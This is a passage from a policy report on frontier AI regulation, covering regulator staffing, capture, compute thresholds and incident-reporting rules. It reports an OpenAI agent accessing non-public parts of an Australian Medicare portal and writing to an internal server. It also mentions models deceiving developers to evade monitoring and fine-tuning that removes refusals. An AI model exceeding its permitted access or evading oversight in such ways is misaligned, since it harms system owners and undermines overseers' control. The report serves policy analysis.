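Developers can outbid all of these bodies. EU job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with little tax. Transformer reports that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and a few have packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. CAISSI's entire budget would pay ten engineers $1 million each and leave nothing for computers. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, so either could assign more staff to testing one model than the EU unit has for all the models on the market.

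Pay is only one reason hiring is difficult in Brussels. The Commission hires only EU citizens for these posts and is under some pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following September. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has since become chief scientific adviser.

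Britain avoided several of these problems. Its institute pays more than the usual civil service rates and hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and in 2025 at least two people left the AI Office to join it.

Outside experts can fill some gaps. The AI Office has its scientific panel of 60 experts, and Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for contractors to help it assess the risks of models. But Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Some of them also test models for developers, which gives them a reason to please both the developers and the regulator.

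### How many evaluators a regulator needs

By a rough calculation, reviewing major releases might occupy about half of a 36-person staff. Suppose six developers each make six major releases a year, which gives the regulator 36 reviews. Each review takes five evaluators 21 working days, about as many as fit into a 30-day window before release. That makes 36 × 5 × 21 = 3,780 working days a year, or about 17 full-time evaluators if each works 220 days.

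The figure rises quickly once the regulator also reviews models that companies use only in-house. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that evaluators spend a third of their time on other work, such as designing tests, reading incident reports and training recruits.

| Models reviewed | Reviews a year | Working days | Full-time evaluators | With a third of time on other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
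| Released models only | 36 | 3,780 | 17 | 26 |
| Plus three in-house models per developer | 54 | 5,670 | 26 | 39 |
| Plus six in-house models per developer | 72 | 7,560 | 34 | 52 |

On these assumptions, the EU unit would have just enough people to review released models, provided that most of its 36 staff were evaluators. It couldn't also review the in-house models. Busy months would strain it further, because the regulator would need 30 evaluators at once if all six developers released a model at the same time.

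The least certain assumption is how many people each review needs and for how long. A team of ten would double every figure, while a minor update to a model might need only a few days. The estimate also leaves out lawyers, investigators and managers, which makes Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff seem reasonable. At €150,000 each per year, including overheads, they would cost €24 million a year, whereas Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for a company like Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. Europe can easily afford the posts, but it may struggle to find people good enough to fill them.

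### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. He argued that companies often want regulation and shape it to their advantage, for example by keeping out competitors. A large AI developer might welcome a mandatory test that a start-up could not afford.

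Capture rarely requires a bribe, because an official who talks to developers every day, and almost never to the people their models might harm, can come to see problems as the developers do. Dependence on company data makes this more likely. A company that supplies the model, the test results and their interpretation has a great deal of influence over which risks the regulator takes seriously.

Voluntary access adds to this dependence. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the American centre tests models under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. If the centre's findings embarrass a company, that company may offer less access later. European officials also relied on voluntary access before August 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model because Anthropic offered it.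 The AI Office can now demand access, which removes much of the pressure to avoid embarrassing companies, but its staff still need a company's engineers to explain what they are looking at.

The movement of staff between regulators and companies is harder to judge. A regulator that refused to hire from AI companies would turn away many of the people best able to detect wrongdoing there. The AI Office's safety unit, for example, recruited Simon Möller from Google. The greater worry is that officials may favour companies that could later hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had often been tougher, perhaps because toughness made them more attractive to those firms.

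The Commission's contracts add to the risk. The posts for 2027 start with one-year contracts and last at most six years, so evaluators have to think about their next job almost from the start, and AI developers are among the most likely employers. Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the posts, but longer contracts would do more to remove the temptation to go easy on a future employer, as would a paid waiting period before an official could join a developer. Recruits who come from developers may own shares in their former employer, and they should sell those shares or stay out of its cases.

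### Who pays

Until about 1970, investors paid the credit rating agencies discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations article. Once bond issuers were paying instead, an issuer who disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis.

The power to choose the rater caused trouble, as did the fees. The comparison therefore fits the White House accord, under which each developer picks and pays its own auditor, better than it fits the single standards body that Hassabis proposed. Developers could look elsewhere for a more lenient verdict, or leave that body, while membership remained voluntary, but not if it were compulsory.

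A law can weaken the link further by fixing what each company owes and having the government collect it. The European Commission charges very large online platforms an annual fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. But even compulsory fees can give companies some influence. American drug companies pay fees towards the review of their medicines, and negotiate review-time targets with the drug regulator every five years.

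Public members hold a majority on FINRA's board, so they can win votes if they vote together. But they may still lack the industry members' knowledge of the business and find it hard to challenge a claim that every industry member accepts. Yearly checks would catch some of the conflicts of interest that public members develop after their appointment, and a ban on consulting for AI companies would prevent others.

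Public funding avoids the conflict of interest that comes with industry money, but it lets politicians weaken the regulator by leaving it with $10 million a year, without ever saying they oppose testing. OpenAI, whose models the American centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may want a competent federal tester for good reasons, or because it would rather deal with one federal body than fifty state regulators, so we can't infer much from its support about how tough the testing is.

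### The dispute over CAISSI

Politicians can also put pressure on a regulator. Some scholars would call this capture only if the politicians were acting for the industry, but the effect on an evaluator who has bad news to report may be much the same.

CAISI has lacked stable leadership for most of 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the centre, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining. Fall resigned after a few months. By November the head of the centre's parent institute was also serving as its acting director.

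The centre also stopped publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's latest executive order. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, the White House planned in October to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed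 to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and the report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned, and promised continued American leadership.

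None of these reports shows that anyone changed a test result, but outsiders would struggle to find out if someone had, because the centre no longer publishes its results. That makes the pause in publication more worrying than the new reporting line. Receiving test results early lets the White House act on them quickly, and this doesn't require withholding them from everyone else.

### Why Congress can't easily protect commissioners

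For most of the past century, Congress could protect the heads of a regulator by letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. The Court rejected it in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which began when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without accusing her of misconduct.

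The argument against protecting regulators from dismissal is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president. On this view, officials who use that power on the president's behalf must answer to the president, who can't control them without being able to dismiss them. An AI commission that investigated companies, wrote binding rules and imposed penalties would be using executive power. Sunstein thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that Congress could make such a commission independent. An AI regulator would also have trouble claiming the Federal Reserve's exception, because it doesn't resemble a central bank.

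Congress can still give the commission weaker protections. It can set fixed terms, require technical qualifications, and fund the commission outside the annual budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows that independent funding does little by itself. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024, but in February 2025 Trump's acting director requested none for the next quarter.

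The ruling concerns the federal government, so a state can still protect its own AI regulators if its constitution allows. The EU could legally make its AI Office independent but has chosen not to. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, which gives an Irish official checking a hiring tool firmer legal protection from political pressure than the AI Office officials in Brussels who supervise OpenAI. According to the Council of the EU document, the AI Office does not face the same independence requirements, and its new powers don't require it to become a separate agency.

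### Political control and accountability

Reasonable arguments support letting elected politicians direct the regulator. Blocking a frontier model could cost a company billions and deprive hospitals or the army of something useful, and voters should be able to remove whoever made that choice. Experts have no special authority on how much risk a country should accept in return for faster medical research. An independent body can also fall under the industry's influence with nobody able to correct it. In an emergency, a president can bring in intelligence agencies and diplomats that a commission can't command.

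A regulator's independence matters most when politicians have reasons to ignore bad news. A government may want a model for its military, or fear that a delay will help China, or have promised a developer a quick decision before an election. The harm from a risky release may appear only after the minister who allowed it has left office. Lobbying is also easier when a developer has to persuade one person rather than several commissioners with separate terms.

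The two cases conflict less if the law separates the finding from the decision. Evaluators would determine what a test showed and publish it, sending dangerous details only to a few cleared legislators. Elected leaders would decide what to do about it and give their reasons. A president could release a model that had failed its tests, but could not easily pretend that it had passed. Congress could require publication even after *Trump v. Slaughter*, since the requirement would leave the president free to dismiss the commissioners. The commissioners would still need some courage to publish a result that might get them dismissed.

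## Deciding which systems and developers are covered

An evaluation unit of 36 people cannot examine every chatbot, spam filter and credit-scoring system in Europe, so legislators have to decide who should bear the heavy duties. They can base this on what people use a system for, the properties of the model, or the size of the company that made it. Most laws combine these tests. The AI Act uses the first two, and the American state laws use the last two.

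### By use

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and reading employees' emotions at work. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the Digital Omnibus added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

A longer list of uses counts as high-risk, including ranking job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Makers of software for these uses will have to manage risks, keep records and let a human oversee the results. These duties start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. A third set of rules, in force since August 2026, covers transparency. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes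 a deepfake must label it. Neither the high-risk rules nor the transparency rules cover a spam filter, but a single system can fall under both, such as a chatbot that interviews job applicants.

Sorting systems by use makes sense for harms like unfair hiring, because the harm to a rejected applicant doesn't depend on how large the software was or how much it cost to train. A bank can also use the same model to score borrowers and to draft emails, and only the scoring needs close supervision.

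The difficulty is defining what counts as a use. South Korea's law has a similar category, "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring and lending. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a system generally stays out of the category if a person with proper authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. An employer can therefore avoid the duties by having a manager approve each rejection, and the regulator has to find out whether the manager actually reviews them. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported the government's statement that no domestic service was in the category at the time.

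A 2025 Texas bill was too broad, covering any automated decision with a material effect on a person's access to a job, a loan or a similar opportunity. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

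They also point out that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. If training has made a model deceptive, a hospital that buys it is unlikely to notice, so a rule addressed to the hospital does not help.

### By model

The usual test for whether a model is covered is its training compute. A rule of thumb for estimating this is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (only the weights used to process each piece of text), and D is the number of text fragments, or tokens. For each token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations, which brings the total to six.

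A model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters that trains on 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore uses

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and this model used almost five times that amount. California's law applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer could double the training data and still stay below that threshold.

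Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. They estimate that computing for the main training run costs roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and failed experiments.

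The three American state laws use nearly identical definitions. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training. A *large* frontier developer, which owes most of the duties, also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same two thresholds. South Korea uses the same compute threshold, but a model must also use state-of-the-art technology and be one that could broadly affect life, safety or fundamental rights.

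| Law | Model test | Company test | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language, images or video | None | August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumed), or the Commission designates it | None | August 2025 |
| California | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
| New York | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | January 2027 |
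| Illinois | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | January 2027 for filing a disclosure statement, January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus the two further conditions | None for the safety duties | January 2026 |

South Korea does have company thresholds, but they determine which foreign companies without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the thresholds as total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily Korean users.

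The European threshold is more flexible than the American ones. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it.

A law could also define coverage by what a model can do instead of by compute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal testing centre develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. This would target what people worry about, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and usually only the developer can. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a rule would reward developers for not testing. A company that never checks whether its model can design a pathogen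 would not learn that it has to report to the state.

### How thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 27 months. Their plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives 17 to 47 months for a tenfold reduction. The estimate is based on models from 2023 and earlier, and pretraining has improved faster in 2026, so the lower half of that range now looks more likely.

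California's governor signed the state's law in September 2025. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a dangerous ability that took 10²⁶ operations then would take 10²⁵ by about December 2027, and the law would not apply to a model trained with that amount.

A growing number of models cross the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about four times a year, which makes the largest training run ten times larger in 20 months. Chips also become cheaper. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a $70 million training run would cost $7 million seven years later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations in 2026 but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If each review took five evaluators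 21 working days, reviewing 200 models would occupy 95 people for a year.

A fixed threshold can miss models that are cheap to train but have dangerous abilities, while covering expensive ones that have fallen well behind the frontier. Lowering it would cover more of the dangerous cheap models, but also more of those that are behind the frontier. A power to update the threshold is useful, but officials would still have to decide which error is worse.

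### Why training compute is a loose guide to danger

In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose the model in the worked example generates a trillion tokens of solved problems, and developers use them to train a new model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³ operations. Training the small model takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³. The total is 9.2 × 10²³, about a fiftieth of the computation used to train the large model and less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. This total includes the computation used to generate the data, which the AI Act's recitals say should count. The small model would contain less general knowledge, but it might have much of the large model's ability at a narrow task such as finding security flaws.

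New York's RAISE Act originally tried to address this by covering distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The 2026 amendment repealed that version, and the new definitions do not mention distillation. The original clause would not have covered the model above, since 9.2 × 10²³ operations cost about $640,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

Developers also continue to train a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers or useful behaviour. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. They nevertheless recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because the later stages usually used only about 1% as much. That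 advice soon became outdated, as Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by mid-2025 industry observers thought the later stages took 10 to 20% of the training budget. California and the EU sensibly count both stages, but they count only the operations used, which don't reflect how much the model improved. If a developer uses 15% more compute and gets the benefit of a fivefold increase, its count towards the threshold rises by only 15%.

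None of the thresholds in the table count the computing a model does after training, when people use it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering and does better the longer it works. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. A user can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is less dangerous than one large model.

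Caputo (2025) expected this approach to weaken because ever-larger pretraining seemed to be ending. That was premature. Developers now pursue larger training runs alongside these other methods, so training compute still matters but explains less of what a model can do.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these limits. In their account, compute predicts how well a model fits its training data, the fit predicts its abilities, and its abilities predict the risk. Each prediction is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

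They still favour a compute threshold for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when precautions such as securing the weights are still possible. The owner of the data centre can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design. Cheating is also hard, because a developer that cuts its training run to stay under the threshold generally gets a worse model, whereas it could deliberately lower a test score without losing much. Training runs that use a lot of compute are also expensive, so the threshold spares universities and small start-ups.

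Under one proposal, the threshold would determine only which developers must notify the regulator, assess the risks and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards each developer needs. Environmental regulators similarly measure a contaminant's concentration first and carry out a full risk assessment only if it is above a set level.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds will probably fail to reduce the risk. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that was outperformed within a year by Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. Llama trained on far more text, which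 narrows the gap in compute, but by the 6ND rule it still used only about a fifth as much as Falcon.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to what a threshold is for. The reply is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds include harmless models, since the developer of such a model only has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation. But it is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the testing stage and so won't be caught there. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how common such models are, and the figures on distillation and efficiency suggest that they will become more common.

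### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. The figure is only an illustration.

Compute is hard to count. A law that uses it to decide which models are covered must specify whether to include work lost when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning while customers use it. It must also specify whether it covers models built on a more efficient design that a covered model invented. Legislators can settle these questions, but each state may settle them differently, and a developer just under the threshold will choose the answer that suits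 it. A company's spending changes more slowly, and officials who are not engineers can follow it.

Their other reason is that some of the danger does not come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal the methods behind its best work, or hire someone who sabotages its safety tests. A rule that covers the whole company can address both risks. It also avoids arguments over when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running.

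A company could most obviously avoid such a law by splitting into several, each spending $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot among so few frontier developers. California's law adds up affiliates' revenue to prevent this kind of evasion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say less about dangerous models from small companies. If the ability to help make a biological weapon spreads to developers far behind the frontier, a rule that covers only the largest spenders will miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" to this, beyond making hospitals, power grids and other essential services harder to attack. They maintain that the biggest developers would still need their own rules, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. That seems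 right, but it makes their proposal a supplement to other rules.

California's law is a compromise. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition, and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill's coverage. According to the statute, smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state may then need another law. A bipartisan U.S. House bill from July 2026 would also base developers' duties on their size.

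### A small firm that modifies an open model

A developer might publish the weights of a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A firm with 12 employees could then download the model, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and make it better at breaking into networks. The extra training would take 10²² operations and cost about $7,000.

In the EU, the firm would not take on a model provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 7,000 times what the firm used. The firm is not a frontier developer in California or New York either, because the test there is based on the computing power that the developer itself has used. An earlier draft from the Illinois General Assembly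 expressly addressed modified versions of frontier models, but the final definition omits that wording. A $1 billion spending test would not cover the firm.

Under South Korea's non-binding guidelines, a company can become responsible for a frontier model if it fine-tunes the model in a way that changes its risk profile, however little computing power that takes.

Rules on how AI is used would cover the firm if it sold the model for ranking job applicants or for making sexual images of real people. A hacking tool is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so only criminal law would apply, probably after an attack.

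Extending frontier rules to every firm that modifies a model would be unworkable, because people publish modified models in enormous numbers. It makes more sense to apply the rules to the original developer, which knows that strangers will alter the model and that it can't recall the weights once they are published. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune a model to find out what it can do. For an open model, this testing should include training the model not to refuse requests, and it should happen before the developer publishes the weights.

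### A large firm that never releases its strongest model

Suppose the in-house hacking model in the invented case above took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Rules on use do little here unless the company uses the model for a listed purpose, such as screening its own job applicants.

Coverage under a compute rule depends on when the duties begin. The EU's duties begin when a model reaches the market, and South Korea's apply to companies that both develop and provide AI. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. If it is also large, it must assess the catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model and send the state a summary, normally every three months. From January 2027, Illinois will bar large frontier developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

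The American laws therefore handle this case better, but they have two gaps. First, a company that sells nothing could train an enormous model and still escape the quarterly summaries if it has no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Second, a more efficient model can fall below the compute threshold. If the company in this case builds a stronger in-house model using only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, California's framework and internal-use duties do not cover it, even though they cover its weaker predecessor.

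A spending test would close both gaps if the duties covered everything the company builds and the regulator could inspect its accounts. A legislature could keep the compute threshold alongside it and apply the heavier duties to any developer that passes either test, whereas California now applies them only to developers that pass both.

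## Requiring developers to disclose and report

A developer that meets one of these coverage tests must first provide information. Under the AI Act and its Code of Practice, most of it goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 rely more on publication, though incident reports and assessments of in-house use go only to state officials.

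The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces its text.

| Duty | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Kept for regulators and for companies that build on the model | None | None | None |
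| Training content | Public summary | Separate law | None | None |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary if the risk calls for it | Published | Published | Published from January 2028 |
| Report on a new model | Full text to the AI Office, public summary if the risk calls for it | Published | Published | Published, with machine-readable summaries |
| Incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
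| Whistleblowers | AI Office reporting tool and an EU directive | Protection and an anonymous internal channel | None in this act | Protection and an anonymous internal channel |
| Labels on AI content | Machine-readable marks, visible labels on deepfakes | Separate law | None in this act | None in this act |

Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they are substantially harmonised and in effect form a national standard. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law another unique state standard, largely because of its 72-hour deadline. A developer that operates in all three states will probably adopt the strictest version of each duty.

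### Documentation and training data

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation. The Code includes a form covering the model's design, size, training compute, energy use and data sources. Developers give part of this information to companies that build on the model, and the rest to regulators on request. For example, a travel agency that builds a booking assistant on the model needs to know the model's limits before it can manage those of the assistant. If the developer won't disclose them, the agency can complain through a channel the Commission opened on 31 July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026).

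Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. In the Commission's template, they list their main datasets and the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A novelist can find out whether a provider scraped a large pirate library, but not whether the provider took her book. California has a separate law on documenting training data. These disclosures help copyright holders and people who study bias, but they reveal little about whether a model can break into a network.

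### Safety frameworks

California law requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the developer will then apply, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither law sets an acceptable level of risk. A developer that promised to decide its thresholds case by case might comply with California's law but would find it harder to comply with New York's.

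The Code requires more. For each of four named risks, such as cyber offence and loss of control, a developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, list the safeguards each tier requires, and add a safety margin. For cyber offence, one tier might be a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The company in the invented case above would have had to estimate when it would have its hacking model and plan safeguards for it. Signatories also promise to develop, sell or use a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they set the criteria for "acceptable" themselves.

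Developers can change their frameworks, and the state laws give them 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. A developer could raise a threshold, release a model the next day that would have failed the old threshold, and explain the change four weeks later. Under the Code, developers send the AI Office the new text and a log of the changes within five business days of the company's final approval.

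### Reports on new models

When a frontier developer releases a model in any of the three states, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in the system card, the technical report that many developers already publish with a new model.

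The Code's Model Report is much more useful to a sceptical official. In it, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning no longer hold. The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. If a developer reports that its model failed every attempt to break into a test network, the samples might show that the model refused to try, or that its tools kept crashing. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report every six months.

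The Model Report is due by the time a model reaches the market, so a model that stays in-house may never have one. Large developers partly fill this gap by sending state officials quarterly summaries of the risks from in-house models. In California a developer may choose another reasonable schedule on its own, but in New York the state's office must agree to it.

### Incident deadlines and definitions

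California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, they must notify the new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first. A company therefore can't delay the report by prolonging its investigation. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief, and developers must report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

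The Code has four deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

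Developers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack can spread before officials hear of it. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. To encourage reporting, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says this may not hold in practice.

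The deadlines matter only if an event counts as an incident. The three states recognise the same four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
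- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last can apply before anyone has come to harm.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia used a public website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and got into parts that the government says were not public. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, and investigators were still examining this in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent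 had reached patient records.

OpenAI told Services Australia, the responsible agency, about the breach on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Albanese made it public two weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government too.

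The table applies each law as if it had been in force and had covered the model. It assumes that OpenAI noticed the breach on the day it happened. If OpenAI noticed later, the deadlines would be later by the same number of days.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does the breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force since January 2026) | Office of Emergency Services | 3 July | Almost certainly not |
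| New York (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 21 June | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 21 June | Almost certainly not |
| EU Code (duties since August 2025) | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 23 June, as a cybersecurity breach | Arguable |
| Australia's planned standards | Australian government | Not yet set | Probably |

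The breach meets none of the four definitions in the state laws. Nobody took OpenAI's weights, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth definition would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and no public account suggests that it did. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the developer would have had nothing to report.

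The Australian government might not have learned of even a reportable breach. The state laws do not require developers to tell the victim. California's officials may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which could include Australia's government.

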